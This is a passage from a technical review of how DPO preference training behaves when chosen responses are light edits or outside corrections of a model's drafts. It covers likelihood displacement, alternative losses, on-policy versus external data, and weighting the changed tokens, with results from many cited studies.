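This has the same form as the condition on the gradients, with the sign reversed, so a higher score predicts a larger fall.

They tested both measures on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. For each measure, they took sets of 512 pairs at five levels of similarity, trained a model on each set with DPO, and tracked the likelihood of the chosen responses. The higher a set's CHES score, the more that likelihood fell, without exception. Edit distance predicted almost nothing, and at nearly every level the chosen responses became more likely on average.

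This result fits the gradient rule, under which the gradients of very similar responses mostly cancel and have little effect in either direction. High CHES scores, by contrast, often came from pairs with a longer rejected response, which adds more positive terms to H⁺ · H⁻. Few pairs in an ordinary dataset are corrections of one another, though, so the result doesn't show that light edits are safe.

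When two responses are similar, DPO can make the preferred one much less likely, even if each is a single token. Razin and colleagues trained models to answer "No" rather than "Never" to a single prompt. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". DPO moves the model along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. "No" and "Never" share their negative meaning, so subtracting one from the other can remove most of it, and what remains may point towards "Yes".

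The same thing happened with refusals. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts and marked refusals as better than compliance. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the winner. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. An editor who polishes the wording of a refusal also produces a pair in which both answers refuse.

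Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the damage. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Filtering is poorly suited to edited targets, though, because it would probably discard most light edits. A light edit leaves H⁺ and H⁻ almost equal, so the pair scores close to zero, while pairs of clearly different responses tend to score below zero.

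### Where the lost probability goes

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) focus on the rejected response. Pushing a token down raises the score of every other token in proportion to its probability, so the tokens that are already likely gain most, which they call the squeezing effect. Suppose the policy gives its most likely token 80%, the chosen token 10%, another token 9% and the rejected token 1%. A push of size 1 against the rejected token alone raises the most likely token to 89% and cuts the chosen token to 5.5%. The effect is stronger when the rejected token is less likely to begin with.

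Ren and Sutherland checked this in small Pythia and Qwen models trained on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, nearly every response they tracked became less likely, including the chosen one and paraphrases of it. They also tracked the sequence made up of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data). This sequence need not be a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration of probability on already likely tokens explains why models can start repeating phrases after preference training.

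Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO also pushes the chosen token up. When both tokens follow the same context and the model's representation of that context stays fixed, this push outweighs the squeeze. In the example above, the chosen token's probability would rise to 23% instead of falling to 5.5%. They prove that it never falls under those conditions. Displacement therefore requires the representations to change during training, or the two tokens to follow different contexts.

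In an edited pair, squeezing should therefore have little effect at the first edited token, where the contexts match, and more in the ending, where they differ. Ren and Sutherland consider the two accounts compatible, but they warn about rejected responses that are unlikely under the policy, while Razin and colleagues warn about pairs of similar responses. An edited pair's responses are similar from the start, but the rejected one was sampled from the policy and becomes unlikely only as training goes on, which suggests trouble late in training rather than early.

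*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports this timing in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses first became more likely, then less likely, as probability moved to responses that appeared in no pair. The paper attributes this to the gradients of the loss with respect to each response's probability. The gradient for the rejected response is π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x) times as large as the gradient for the chosen one, so it dominates as the rejected response becomes rarer, and lowers the chosen response's probability through the tokens they share. This ratio partly reflects the use of probabilities, however. With respect to log-probabilities, the two gradients are always equal in size, at βσ(−βm).

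Other studies also attribute squeezing to the push against the rejected response. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, and proposes a training method that avoids sharp regions. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds that squeezing occurs in models that handle images and text when the rejected response is an "easy negative", meaning that the loss is already small but the push against the response is still large.

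### Changing the loss

The most direct remedy for an edited pair is to leave out the shared ending. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) writes down a DPO loss that compares only the replacement span with the original span, after the same opening. The margin becomes

m = log [π(e⁺ | x, a) / π₀(e⁺ | x, a)] − log [π(e⁻ | x, a) / π₀(e⁻ | x, a)]

The paper mentions this as an alternative to its imitation loss and leaves a comparison to future work. The policy would get no practice continuing from the correction, and within a long span the problem of different contexts returns on a smaller scale.

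Most remedies still train on the whole responses but change the loss. Let r⁺ and r⁻ be the chosen and rejected responses' gains in log-probability over the reference model, so that m = r⁺ − r⁻. Adding an SFT term rewards the policy for making the chosen response likely in absolute terms. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) considers such combined losses for machine translation, with a corrected translation as the chosen response. DPO-Positive, from the *Smaug* paper, adds a penalty only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. DPO-Shift multiplies r⁻ by a number f below 1, and Gate-DPO multiplies it by a number g that shrinks as the rejected response becomes unlikely.

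*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces anchored preference optimization (APO). One version, APO-zero, uses separate terms to raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. Each term's effect fades once the probability of its response has moved far from its value under the reference model. Another version, APO-down, lowers both probabilities but lowers the rejected response's more, which makes sense when the policy is already better than the chosen responses.

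The last two columns give each loss at the start of training and after the change described earlier, in which the log-probability of the chosen response falls from −10 to −12 and that of the rejected response falls from −10 to −16. β is 0.1, and the other settings are illustrative.

| Method | Loss | Start | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻)) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| DPO with SFT term, λ = 0.1 | DPO loss − λ log π(y⁺) | 1.69 | 1.71 |
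| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | −log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻ − λ max(0, −r⁺))) | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| APO-zero | −σ(βr⁺) + σ(βr⁻) | 0 | −0.10 |
| APO-down | σ(βr⁺) − σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻)) | 0 | −0.15 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | −log σ(β(r⁺ − f r⁻)) | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Gate-DPO, g = 0.1 | −log σ(β(r⁺ − g r⁻)) | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The SFT term, DPO-Positive and a nearly closed gate all discourage this movement. DPO-Shift still rewards it unless f is below a third. APO-zero also rewards it, although D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed that loss to raise the chosen response's probability. The push against a similar rejected response can carry over to the chosen one and keep its probability from rising.

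These methods weight the two responses differently, so the shared opening of an edited pair no longer cancels out. The SFT term and DPO-Shift both train the policy to write that opening, as SFT would, which brings back some of the risk of teaching errors that the editor missed. APO-down makes the opening less likely, even if nothing is wrong with it.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that DPO-Positive's penalty becomes substantial only as the chosen response's probability approaches zero, and that a policy can still minimize the loss by driving the rejected response's probability to zero. In its experiments, rejected responses still heavily influenced training. How soon the penalty becomes substantial also depends on λ. With λ = 5, the penalty already outweighs the margin in the example above.

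Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) prove in *DPO-Shift* that, compared with an ordinary DPO step, a step with f below 1 raises the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to (1 − f) g⁺ · g⁻, but usually yields a smaller margin. The dot product of the gradients was positive for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs they checked, so most chosen responses would end up with a higher log-probability than under DPO. They recommend keeping f close to 1 to preserve the margin. They also report better results than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B.

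Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, argue that pushing a rejected response down is useful until it has become very unlikely. Their gate is

g = σ(α(s − τ))

where s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, or alternatively their tenth percentile. With τ at 0.10 and α at 50, the gate is nearly open when s is 0.2 and nearly closed when s is 0.01. They compared several methods on Pythia-410M, using 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives changes in log-probability from the start of preference training.

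| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

IPO trains toward a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, and Cal-DPO ties the rewards to fixed targets. Both avoided most of the damage without a gate, which suggests that much of it comes from pushing the margin higher than necessary. Responses from the gated models also consistently won pairwise comparisons across 32 combinations of judge, model, objective and gate.

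The second row is Ren and Sutherland's remedy, which makes the rejected response more likely before DPO begins so that pushing it down causes less squeezing. In their own tests, it beat ordinary SFT followed by DPO in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% judged by Claude, after four epochs of DPO. In Mouiche and Bahi's test, it didn't help the chosen responses, though it slightly reduced the harm to unrelated ones. DPO-Shift also had a much smaller effect in this test than its original results suggest, perhaps because of the choice of f or the much smaller model.

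A gate of this kind might not detect a light edit. Suppose the draft has 100 tokens and training has lowered the probability of its wrong year to 0.001, while the other 99 tokens are still at 0.9. The geometric mean is 0.84 and the tenth percentile is 0.9, so the gate stays fully open and DPO keeps lowering the probability of a year that is already very unlikely under the policy. A gate computed only on the edited span would close.

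### The case for small differences

The main advantage of small edits is that they isolate the error. Training on very different responses, to avoid the displacement that similar ones may cause, would give up that advantage. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue for pairs with as few irrelevant differences as possible. In their method, CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), the policy answers a prompt and a stronger model minimally revises the answer to improve its clarity, correctness and engagement. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one.

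They tested CLAIR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and GPT-4 Turbo as the reviser. They compared it with three other ways of building pairs for the same prompts:

- GPT-4 Turbo ranked two samples from Llama.
- The pair came from existing UltraFeedback answers by other models, already ranked. About 80% of the winners came from models weaker than Llama.
- GPT-4 Turbo wrote a fresh answer as the chosen response, with a Llama sample as the rejected one.

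The last comparison is the most informative, because the same strong model writes the chosen responses in both cases and only the revising differs. Each training run lasted 18 epochs, and the model was tested after each one on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored 41.45% before training. The table shows the change from that score in percentage points at the best of the 18 checkpoints, with the average change across all 18 in brackets.

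| Pairs | Word overlap within pairs | DPO | Best method for these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revisions | 43% | +0.55 (−1.68) | APO-zero: +7.65 (+2.93) |
| Two Llama samples | 39% | +4.00 (+0.56) | APO-zero: +4.65 (+0.02) |
| Other models' answers | 18% | +1.10 (−0.74) | APO-down: +2.70 (+0.64) |
| Fresh GPT-4 Turbo answers | 24% | −5.00 (−6.94) | SFT: +2.45 (+0.49) |

DPO made Llama clearly worse when the training data used fresh answers from GPT-4 Turbo, and left its performance roughly unchanged when the data used GPT-4 Turbo's revisions. APO-zero produced the largest gain in the study from the same revisions, closing 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. The probabilities of chosen and rejected responses moved in much the same way on both datasets, so displacement alone does not explain the difference in scores. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that DPO exploits any difference between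 the responses, and that more of the differences are relevant when one response is a revision of the other.

DPO itself gained more from ranking two of Llama's own samples than from the revisions. On every dataset, DPO first behaved like APO-zero and then like APO-down, lowering the likelihood of both responses for most of training. This is the late reversal expected from the gradients. On held-out CLAIR pairs, the original answers were still more likely than the revisions after training, although the margins were positive.

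CLAIR's lead also depends on the test. On a later version of MixEval-Hard, APO-zero gained at best 5.95 points with CLAIR and 5.35 with Llama's own samples, and DPO gained 5.05 with CLAIR. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges open-ended answers, training on Llama's own samples gave the best result, a gain of 7.63 points, compared with 5.08 for APO-zero on CLAIR. Choosing the best of 18 checkpoints by its score on the test itself also overstates the gain a developer could expect in practice.

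The revisions changed far more text than correcting a date would. The average edit distance between an original and its revision was 1,108 characters, compared with 1,258 between two Llama samples. In one published example, GPT-4 Turbo corrected a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three, but also added a remark about the city's status as a culinary capital. The revisions may also have favoured length, since DPO on CLAIR made Llama's answers 966 characters longer on average, and APO-zero made them 520 longer. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest telling the reviser not to add length.

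Razin and colleagues recommend clearly distinct responses, while D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend minimal contrasts. These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because two responses can be nearly identical and still differ in an important way. For example, changing 1899 to 1889 makes a false statement true. But ordinary datasets contain many pairs with no important difference, such as two polite refusals in different words. Yang, Jiang and colleagues found a pair in UltraFeedback in which the chosen and rejected responses were both "Female."

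None of these experiments used DPO to train on one-word corrections, so it is unknown how often such pairs make the correction less likely. A developer can easily check by tracking the log-probabilities of the opening, the edit and the ending separately. If the edit's log-probability rises while the ending's falls, the policy is learning the right year but becoming less likely to write the rest of the answer. Comparing only the edited spans, or giving them extra weight, would then make more sense than stopping training early.

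## When the preferred response is improbable under the reference model

Some corrections differ so much from the policy's own writing that the reference model assigns them almost no probability. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can never learn such corrections. Their remedy, OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO), first uses SFT to make the corrections likely, then runs DPO from the resulting model. It greatly reduced hallucination in models that describe images. Their argument is wrong as stated, but a weaker version holds and helps explain when outside corrections are hard to learn.

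### Whether DPO can learn an improbable response

DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty. If the trained policy gives a response probability p and the reference model gives it probability q, the response adds p log(p/q) to the divergence. With p fixed, this term grows without limit as q approaches zero. From this, Yang and colleagues conclude that no policy trained on this objective can learn such a response.

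The divergence is infinite only if q is exactly zero. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token, and therefore every response, a probability above zero. The term also grows slowly. Suppose q is e⁻¹⁰⁰ and the trained policy writes the correction 1% of the time. The correction then adds 0.01 × (100 − 4.6), or about 0.95 nats, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is below 0.1. (Software often excludes unlikely tokens when it samples, but the DPO loss uses the full distribution.)

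The exact solution of the objective gives a better idea of the cost. Dividing the solution for a correction y⁺ by the solution for a draft y⁻ removes Z(x):

log [π*(y⁺ | x) / π*(y⁻ | x)] = log [π₀(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] + [r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)] / β

With β at 0.1, one unit of reward offsets ten nats of improbability. In the earlier example, three unlikely edits to a 100-token answer made it 20.4 nats less likely than the draft, so a reward difference of about 2 makes the two equally likely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a judge who prefers the correction about 89% of the time. A 200-token answer by another writer might be one nat per token less likely than the policy's own. It would need a reward difference of 20, which corresponds to a judge who prefers the draft once in about 500 million comparisons. Wholesale replacement therefore needs a much larger reward difference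 than light edits do. DPO training can go past this optimum, because if the correction is always labeled as better, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) points out that DPO and related methods can train on data from any source, because the equation linking reward to probability holds for every response. The paper's own method sets an explicit target for each response, based on its rank among the reference model's samples. In the method's simplest form, with β at 0.1, a response that beats every sample should become ten times as likely as under the reference model, whereas DPO sets no limit on the increase. For a correction with a log-probability of −30.9, a tenfold increase means a rise to −28.6, so the policy would still almost never write it.

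In *P2-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) go further than Yang and colleagues and call it "mathematically impossible" to learn responses that the reference model would never generate. They argue that as the reference probability approaches zero, the implicit reward β log(π/π₀) goes to infinity and the weight of the training update goes to zero. But this happens only if the policy's own probability stays fixed. Training starts with the policy and the reference model identical, so their ratio is 1 and the implicit reward is 0, however unlikely the response. The weight, σ(−βm), is 0.5 for every pair at that point.

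Yang and colleagues also give 0.5 as the starting weight, and their account of what happens next is more convincing. A rare token can gain a lot of log-probability. It gains 4.6 nats when its probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, whereas a token that already has probability 0.5 can gain at most 0.7. Suppose a correction has 20 tokens with a probability of one in a million each, and training raises them all to one in ten thousand. The margin is now 92, and with β at 0.1 the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0001. The pair now contributes almost nothing to training, even though the policy is still very unlikely to write the correction.

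A light edit keeps much more of its weight. If three edited tokens each rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.5, the margin is about 19 and the weight is still 0.13. The margin also grows when the rejected response becomes less likely, which can shrink the weight before the corrected response has become any more likely. The effect is probably milder in practice, because common optimizers such as Adam rescale updates by their recent size. A pair therefore loses influence mainly when its weight shrinks faster than the weights of other pairs.

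### Pairing outside solutions with the model's own mistakes

Yan and colleagues measured what happens to improbable chosen responses by training Baichuan2-33B with DPO on 5,826 pairs of mathematics solutions. The chosen solutions came from Baichuan2-33B or the dataset, and the rejected ones came from Baichuan2-33B or a small Qwen model. Yan and colleagues report that it is common in industry to pair a chosen solution from the dataset with a rejected one from the model being trained. This resembles training on corrections, except that the dataset solution was not based on the model's attempt.

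The table shows average log-probabilities per token before and after training, and the share of test answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks. The model trained on MATH problems but not on SuperCLUE.

| Chosen / rejected | Chosen | Rejected | MATH | SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 25.7% | 79.5% |
| Own / own | −0.360 → −0.363 | −0.363 → −0.367 | 29.9% | 80.2% |
| Dataset / own | −1.431 → −1.273 | −0.353 → −0.425 | 29.2% | 72.2% |
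| Own / Qwen | −0.346 → −0.344 | −1.120 → −1.433 | 28.2% | 74.8% |
| Dataset / Qwen | −1.284 → −1.227 | −1.145 → −1.223 | 28.6% | 80.2% |

The improbable dataset solutions became more likely, which contradicts the claim that DPO cannot learn them. The model's own chosen solutions became slightly less likely, a mild case of likelihood displacement. But the dataset solutions were still improbable. Their typical token probability rose from 0.24 to 0.28, compared with 0.70 for the model's own answers before training. If both responses in a pair had 200 tokens, these changes would give a margin of about 46 and reduce the weight to about 0.01, a fiftieth of its starting value, as the weaker version of the argument predicts.

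Yan and colleagues call the mixed design detrimental, and its average over the two tests was slightly below the untrained model's. The drop came from SuperCLUE, where the score fell by 7.3 points. On MATH, the mixed design did nearly as well as training on the model's own answers, though the gain was in the quality of the working and the share of correct answers hardly changed. There was no such fall on SuperCLUE when both solutions came from outside the model, so improbable text alone can't explain it. The two solutions in a mixed pair come from different sources, so DPO can also learn irrelevant differences in style. This risk is smaller with edited targets.

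The paper's results for the smaller Baichuan2-13B are weaker evidence for on-policy data than they seem. The supposedly on-policy answers came from the 33B model, because the 13B model couldn't produce enough good ones. Yan and colleagues consider the two models' outputs nearly identical in distribution, but the 13B model gave these answers a log-probability of −0.92 per token, and the 33B model −0.36. Training on them raised the 13B model's average share of full marks from 32.2% to 37.1%, the best result of the four designs. The small model therefore did best with answers from a stronger related model, which differed moderately from its own.

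### What SFT adds before DPO

Yang and colleagues tested OPA-DPO on LLaVA-1.5, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They took 4,800 examples from an existing preference dataset and used its preferred answers as ground truth. The procedure has four steps:

1. LLaVA answers a question about an image.
2. GPT-4V compares the answer with the image and the ground-truth answer, grades each sentence for hallucination, and rewrites faulty sentences with as few changes as possible.
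3. SFT trains LLaVA on the corrected answers and the ground-truth answers.
4. DPO trains the resulting model to prefer both kinds of answer to LLaVA's original one. The model from step 3 serves as the new reference model.

The corrections were sometimes wrong. GPT-4V hallucinated in some of its feedback, and according to its instructions, the ground-truth answers could be incomplete or wrong.

The table shows results on AMBER, a test in which models describe 1,004 images. The hallucination rate is the share of descriptions that mention something absent from the image, and coverage is the share of the image's objects that the descriptions mention.

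| Training | 7B: hallucination | 7B: coverage | 13B: hallucination | 13B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 31.8% | 51.9% |
| SFT only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 54.1% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 27.5% | 50.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 12.8% | 48.3% |

Combining SFT and DPO clearly works best. For the 7B model, though, DPO lowered the hallucination rate about as much without SFT (12.1 points) as after it (11.6 points). If DPO could learn nothing from improbable corrections until SFT had made them likely, it should have done far better after SFT. The 13B results fit that explanation better, since DPO lowered the rate by 4.3 points without SFT and by 8.6 points after it.

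DPO alone reduced hallucination without making the corrected answers noticeably more likely. Yang and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of 200 heavily revised answers barely changed. DPO probably worked mainly by making the faulty originals less likely. That would also explain why coverage fell whenever DPO was used, since a model can avoid errors by mentioning less. Coverage rose after SFT alone.

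By measured divergence, DPO moved the policy little in either case. Averaged over the tokens of the same 200 answers, the 7B model was 0.039 nats from its starting point after DPO alone, 0.276 after SFT alone, and 0.371 after the full method. The DPO stage after SFT left the model only 0.025 nats from its new reference model, so DPO moved the policy slightly less after SFT than without it. The 13B model showed the same pattern.

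Yang and colleagues attribute the small movement to the KL constraint. The learning rates may be a simpler explanation, since SFT started at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and DPO at 10⁻⁶, a twentieth of that. Running DPO alone at several higher learning rates would help separate the two explanations. SFT also gave the full method two extra passes through the data.

The DPO loss had two additional terms. One rewards the model for assigning a good answer a higher probability with the intact image than with 30% of its pixels masked. The other, called an anchor, penalizes a fall in the good answer's probability. With both terms, 0.6% of the 7B model's descriptions ended in endless repetition. The rate was 15.7% without the image term, 6.7% without the anchor, and 15.1% without either. Both terms push the good answer's probability up, so removing them may have allowed likelihood displacement. A developer who copies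 only the SFT step and then runs ordinary DPO could therefore get worse results than those in the table.

Comparisons with other methods don't settle how much the SFT step matters. RLAIF-V trains on pairs of the model's own samples, ranked by another model. With 16,000 examples, its 7B version hallucinated in 16.2% of AMBER descriptions, compared with 11.6% for OPA-DPO, but it covered 50.4% of objects and scored better on MMHal-Bench, a question-answering test. HSA-DPO trains on corrections by GPT-4 and GPT-4V without first making them likely. Its 13B version hallucinated in 13.4% of descriptions after training on 8,000 such examples, close to OPA-DPO's 12.8%. The HSA-DPO figure comes from another paper, so the conditions may differ, but it suggests that DPO can use improbable corrections.

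Zhang and colleagues avoid outside corrections. Their model generates a chosen answer when given the image and an enlarged crop of the relevant region, and a rejected answer when that region is partly erased. A second kind of pair contrasts answers to clean and noisy images. They report better results than strong baselines that use human feedback, with similar amounts of data. They call the pairs on-policy by definition, but the pairs are on-policy only in the sense that the model generated them. An answer generated with the close-up may be unlikely when the model is given only the ordinary image, especially if the close-up revealed a detail the model had missed. Zhang and colleagues discard answers that are too improbable under the model, which suggests that having the model generate the answers was not enough to make them probable.

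### When answers from outside work better

In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared training on a model's own answers with training on answers from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In each case, they sampled five answers per prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as a pair. For a version of Mistral 7B with SFT but little other post-training, Qwen's answers produced a clearly higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Models that had already been through extensive instruction training did slightly better with their own answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 22.6% to 48.1% with its own answers and to 46.9% with Qwen's. Gemma-2-9B rose from 47.9% to 68.4% with its own answers and to 65.8% with Qwen's.

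The answers from outside were much less likely under these models. Wang and colleagues use a measure of likelihood that adjusts for length:

w = exp( (1/T) Σₜ log [π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / Σᵥ π(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)²] )

T is the number of tokens in the response. The sum over v is the average probability of a token sampled at that position, so w is near 1 for text the policy might have written. Gemma's own answers scored 0.91 and Qwen's 0.54. By the same measure, the 100-token answer with three edits would score about 0.91, assuming the policy is as confident at the edited positions as elsewhere. A lightly edited answer can be as close to the policy as one it sampled, so the disadvantages of Qwen's answers are weak evidence about the effects of light edits.

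Wang and colleagues then combined the two sources by having the stronger model write the first two to eight tokens of an answer and the policy write the rest. This kept Gemma's w at 0.90 and raised the reward nearly to the level of Qwen's own answers. Training on the resulting pairs gave Gemma a win rate of 71.9%. The join should cause little trouble because the policy continues from the stronger model's opening.

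A few words can change an answer a lot. In one example, the policy declined when a prompt asked for a specific event, but described one in detail when its answer started with "A few years ago". The reward rose, although the event may well have been invented. The method's benefit is also somewhat uncertain, because Wang and colleagues searched for good training settings for it but used recommended settings for the comparison with the model's own answers.

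Gemma also rewrote Qwen's answers in its own style. The rewritten answers scored only 0.68 on w, and training on them with DPO gave 68.4%, no better than training on Gemma's own samples. With WPO, a variant of DPO that gives less weight to pairs with unlikely responses, the rewritten answers reached 75.7%. The lower weight seems to have limited the harm from unlikely responses while keeping much of the benefit of better content. On Arena-Hard, a test with more difficult prompts, the borrowed openings still did better than rewriting.

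Sun, Li and colleagues (*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, 2025) suggest that the right source of answers depends on how far training has progressed. They trained three models for two rounds, each round using either existing answers from other models ("outside") or fresh samples from the current model ("own"). The same preference model ranked all the pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

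| Training | Llama-3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Outside | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Outside, then outside | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Outside, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then outside | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own answers than from outside ones. Zephyr, which had only been through SFT, did best by a wide margin when trained on outside answers first and its own afterwards. Phi-2 usually did better with outside answers, but most of the differences are around one point on a test with 805 prompts, so they could easily be noise.

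Sun and colleagues propose two stages. In the first, the model has learned little about what people prefer and benefits from diverse answers, while in the second it benefits more from good ones. To separate diversity and quality from the answers' source, they also trained Zephyr on answers by Llama-3, which were better than the existing outside answers but less varied. In the first round, Llama-3's answers brought Zephyr to 13.5, almost the same as its own answers did. When the first round used the outside answers, a second round on Llama-3's answers brought Zephyr to 29.3, compared with 23.8 for more of the outside answers and 33.3 for its own. Source alone can't explain this pattern, because Llama-3's answers came from a different model in both rounds but helped much more in the second than in the first, when they helped about as little as Zephyr's own.

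Their test for the current stage takes two answers from the policy and two from outside for each prompt, and has the preference model compare each of the policy's answers with each of the outside ones. If the outside answers win more often, the developer should train on them. The policy's own answers initially won 62% of comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, and the test correctly predicted the better source for each model in the first round. The test failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers. Zephyr's new answers won 58% of comparisons, but training on outside answers still helped more.

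The test compares quality, not diversity or distance from the policy, so its success suggests that what Sun and colleagues call a stage depends largely on whether the outside answers are better than what the policy can already write. The evidence is also narrower than two separate papers might suggest, because the models overlap. Both teams used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Zephyr and the Mistral model in Wang and colleagues' experiment are both versions of Mistral 7B after SFT, from the same project.

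### Sampling the correction from the policy

When the policy can produce the right correction itself, a developer may not need outside text. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) applies this to mathematics. A person or GPT-4 finds the first wrong step in a solution. The policy then generates several continuations from the correct steps before it, and software keeps those that reach the right final answer. The first step of such a continuation becomes the chosen response, and the wrong step becomes the rejected one. A further check removes chosen steps that are wrong despite leading to the right answer.

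With about 10,000 such pairs, accuracy on the MATH test rose from 61.7% to 64.7% for a fine-tuned Qwen2-72B, and from 54.8% to 55.8% for a 7B model. Lai and colleagues report that steps sampled from the policy worked better than steps written by people or GPT-4. Much like Yang and colleagues, they say that steps from outside the policy start with much lower log-probabilities, which shrinking gradients make hard to raise.

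That effect should be weaker for a single step than for a whole answer, because fewer unlikely tokens add to the margin. The way the steps were selected could also explain the result. Each sampled step has already led the policy to a correct answer at least once, whereas GPT-4's step may be equally correct but start a method that the policy can't finish. Lai and colleagues' result may therefore partly reflect how useful a step is to this particular model, which is related to the step's probability but distinct from it.

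As with other ways of selecting among samples, a problem drops out of the training data if none of the continuations is right.

### When quality outweighs distance

A developer can estimate both distance and quality before training. The distance is the gap in log-probability between the draft and the correction, multiplied by β to put it on the same scale as reward. To estimate quality, a judge should compare the correction with several of the policy's own samples, because a single bad draft is easy to beat. If the policy's samples are often as good as the correction, sampled text is safer, as it was for Llama-3.

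The gain in quality should easily outweigh the loss in probability under the reference model when the edit is small and the policy rarely or never gets the point right. Changing 1899 to 1889 might lower the log-probability by about seven nats, or 0.7 units of reward with β at 0.1. A complete rewrite that mainly improves the style of an already correct answer may lower it by the equivalent of 20 units for very little benefit.

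The difficult cases are long corrections with content that the policy can't produce. For these, the results for OPA-DPO and the Mistral models favour using the outside text, with SFT first or a later round of training on the policy's own answers. SFT can itself cause hallucination and forgetting. A borrowed opening is a less demanding alternative when the policy needs only a little guidance, but it won't help if the missing fact comes in the last sentence.

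## Giving credit to the words that were changed

Developers who train on edited answers usually have both versions, so they can tell exactly which words changed. SFT doesn't use this information, and DPO cancels out only the unchanged text before the first edit. Other methods give the changed words extra weight or their own rewards. The general problem of working out which tokens or steps made a response good or bad is called credit assignment.

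### From two texts to a signal for each token

Software finds the changes by aligning the draft with the edited answer. The usual tool is edit distance, counted here in tokens. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i tokens of the draft and the first j tokens of the edited answer. Then

D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

where c is 0 if the two tokens match and 1 if they differ. The three options delete a token, insert one, and keep or replace one. The software fills in a table of these distances, then traces the cheapest path back through it to label every token.

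The full edit of Sample A reads, "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1889. It was ready in time for its fair. It is 330 metres tall." If each word is one token, the alignment contains four replacements. 1889 replaces 1899, and the other three turn "ten years late" into "ready in time", word by word. The remaining 16 words match. The algorithm only minimizes the number of changes, so its pairing of "ten" with "ready" has no meaning.

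A developer can use the labels as weights in SFT or DPO. The labels can also help train a reward model that scores the tokens of new, unedited answers.

### Weighting the corrected segments in DPO

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, tried such weights on Muffin, a model that answers questions about images. Annotators corrected the hallucinated segments in Muffin's answers to about 1,400 prompts. The answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections were about objects, 20% about positions and 17% about numbers.

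The corrected answer is the chosen response and the original is the rejected one. In the DPO loss, Yu and colleagues replace each response's log-probability with a weighted average:

s(y | x) = (1/N) [ Σ(unchanged) log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) + γ Σ(changed) log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of changed ones, and γ is 5. In the Eiffel Tower answer, the four changed words make up 20% of the text but receive 56% of the weight.

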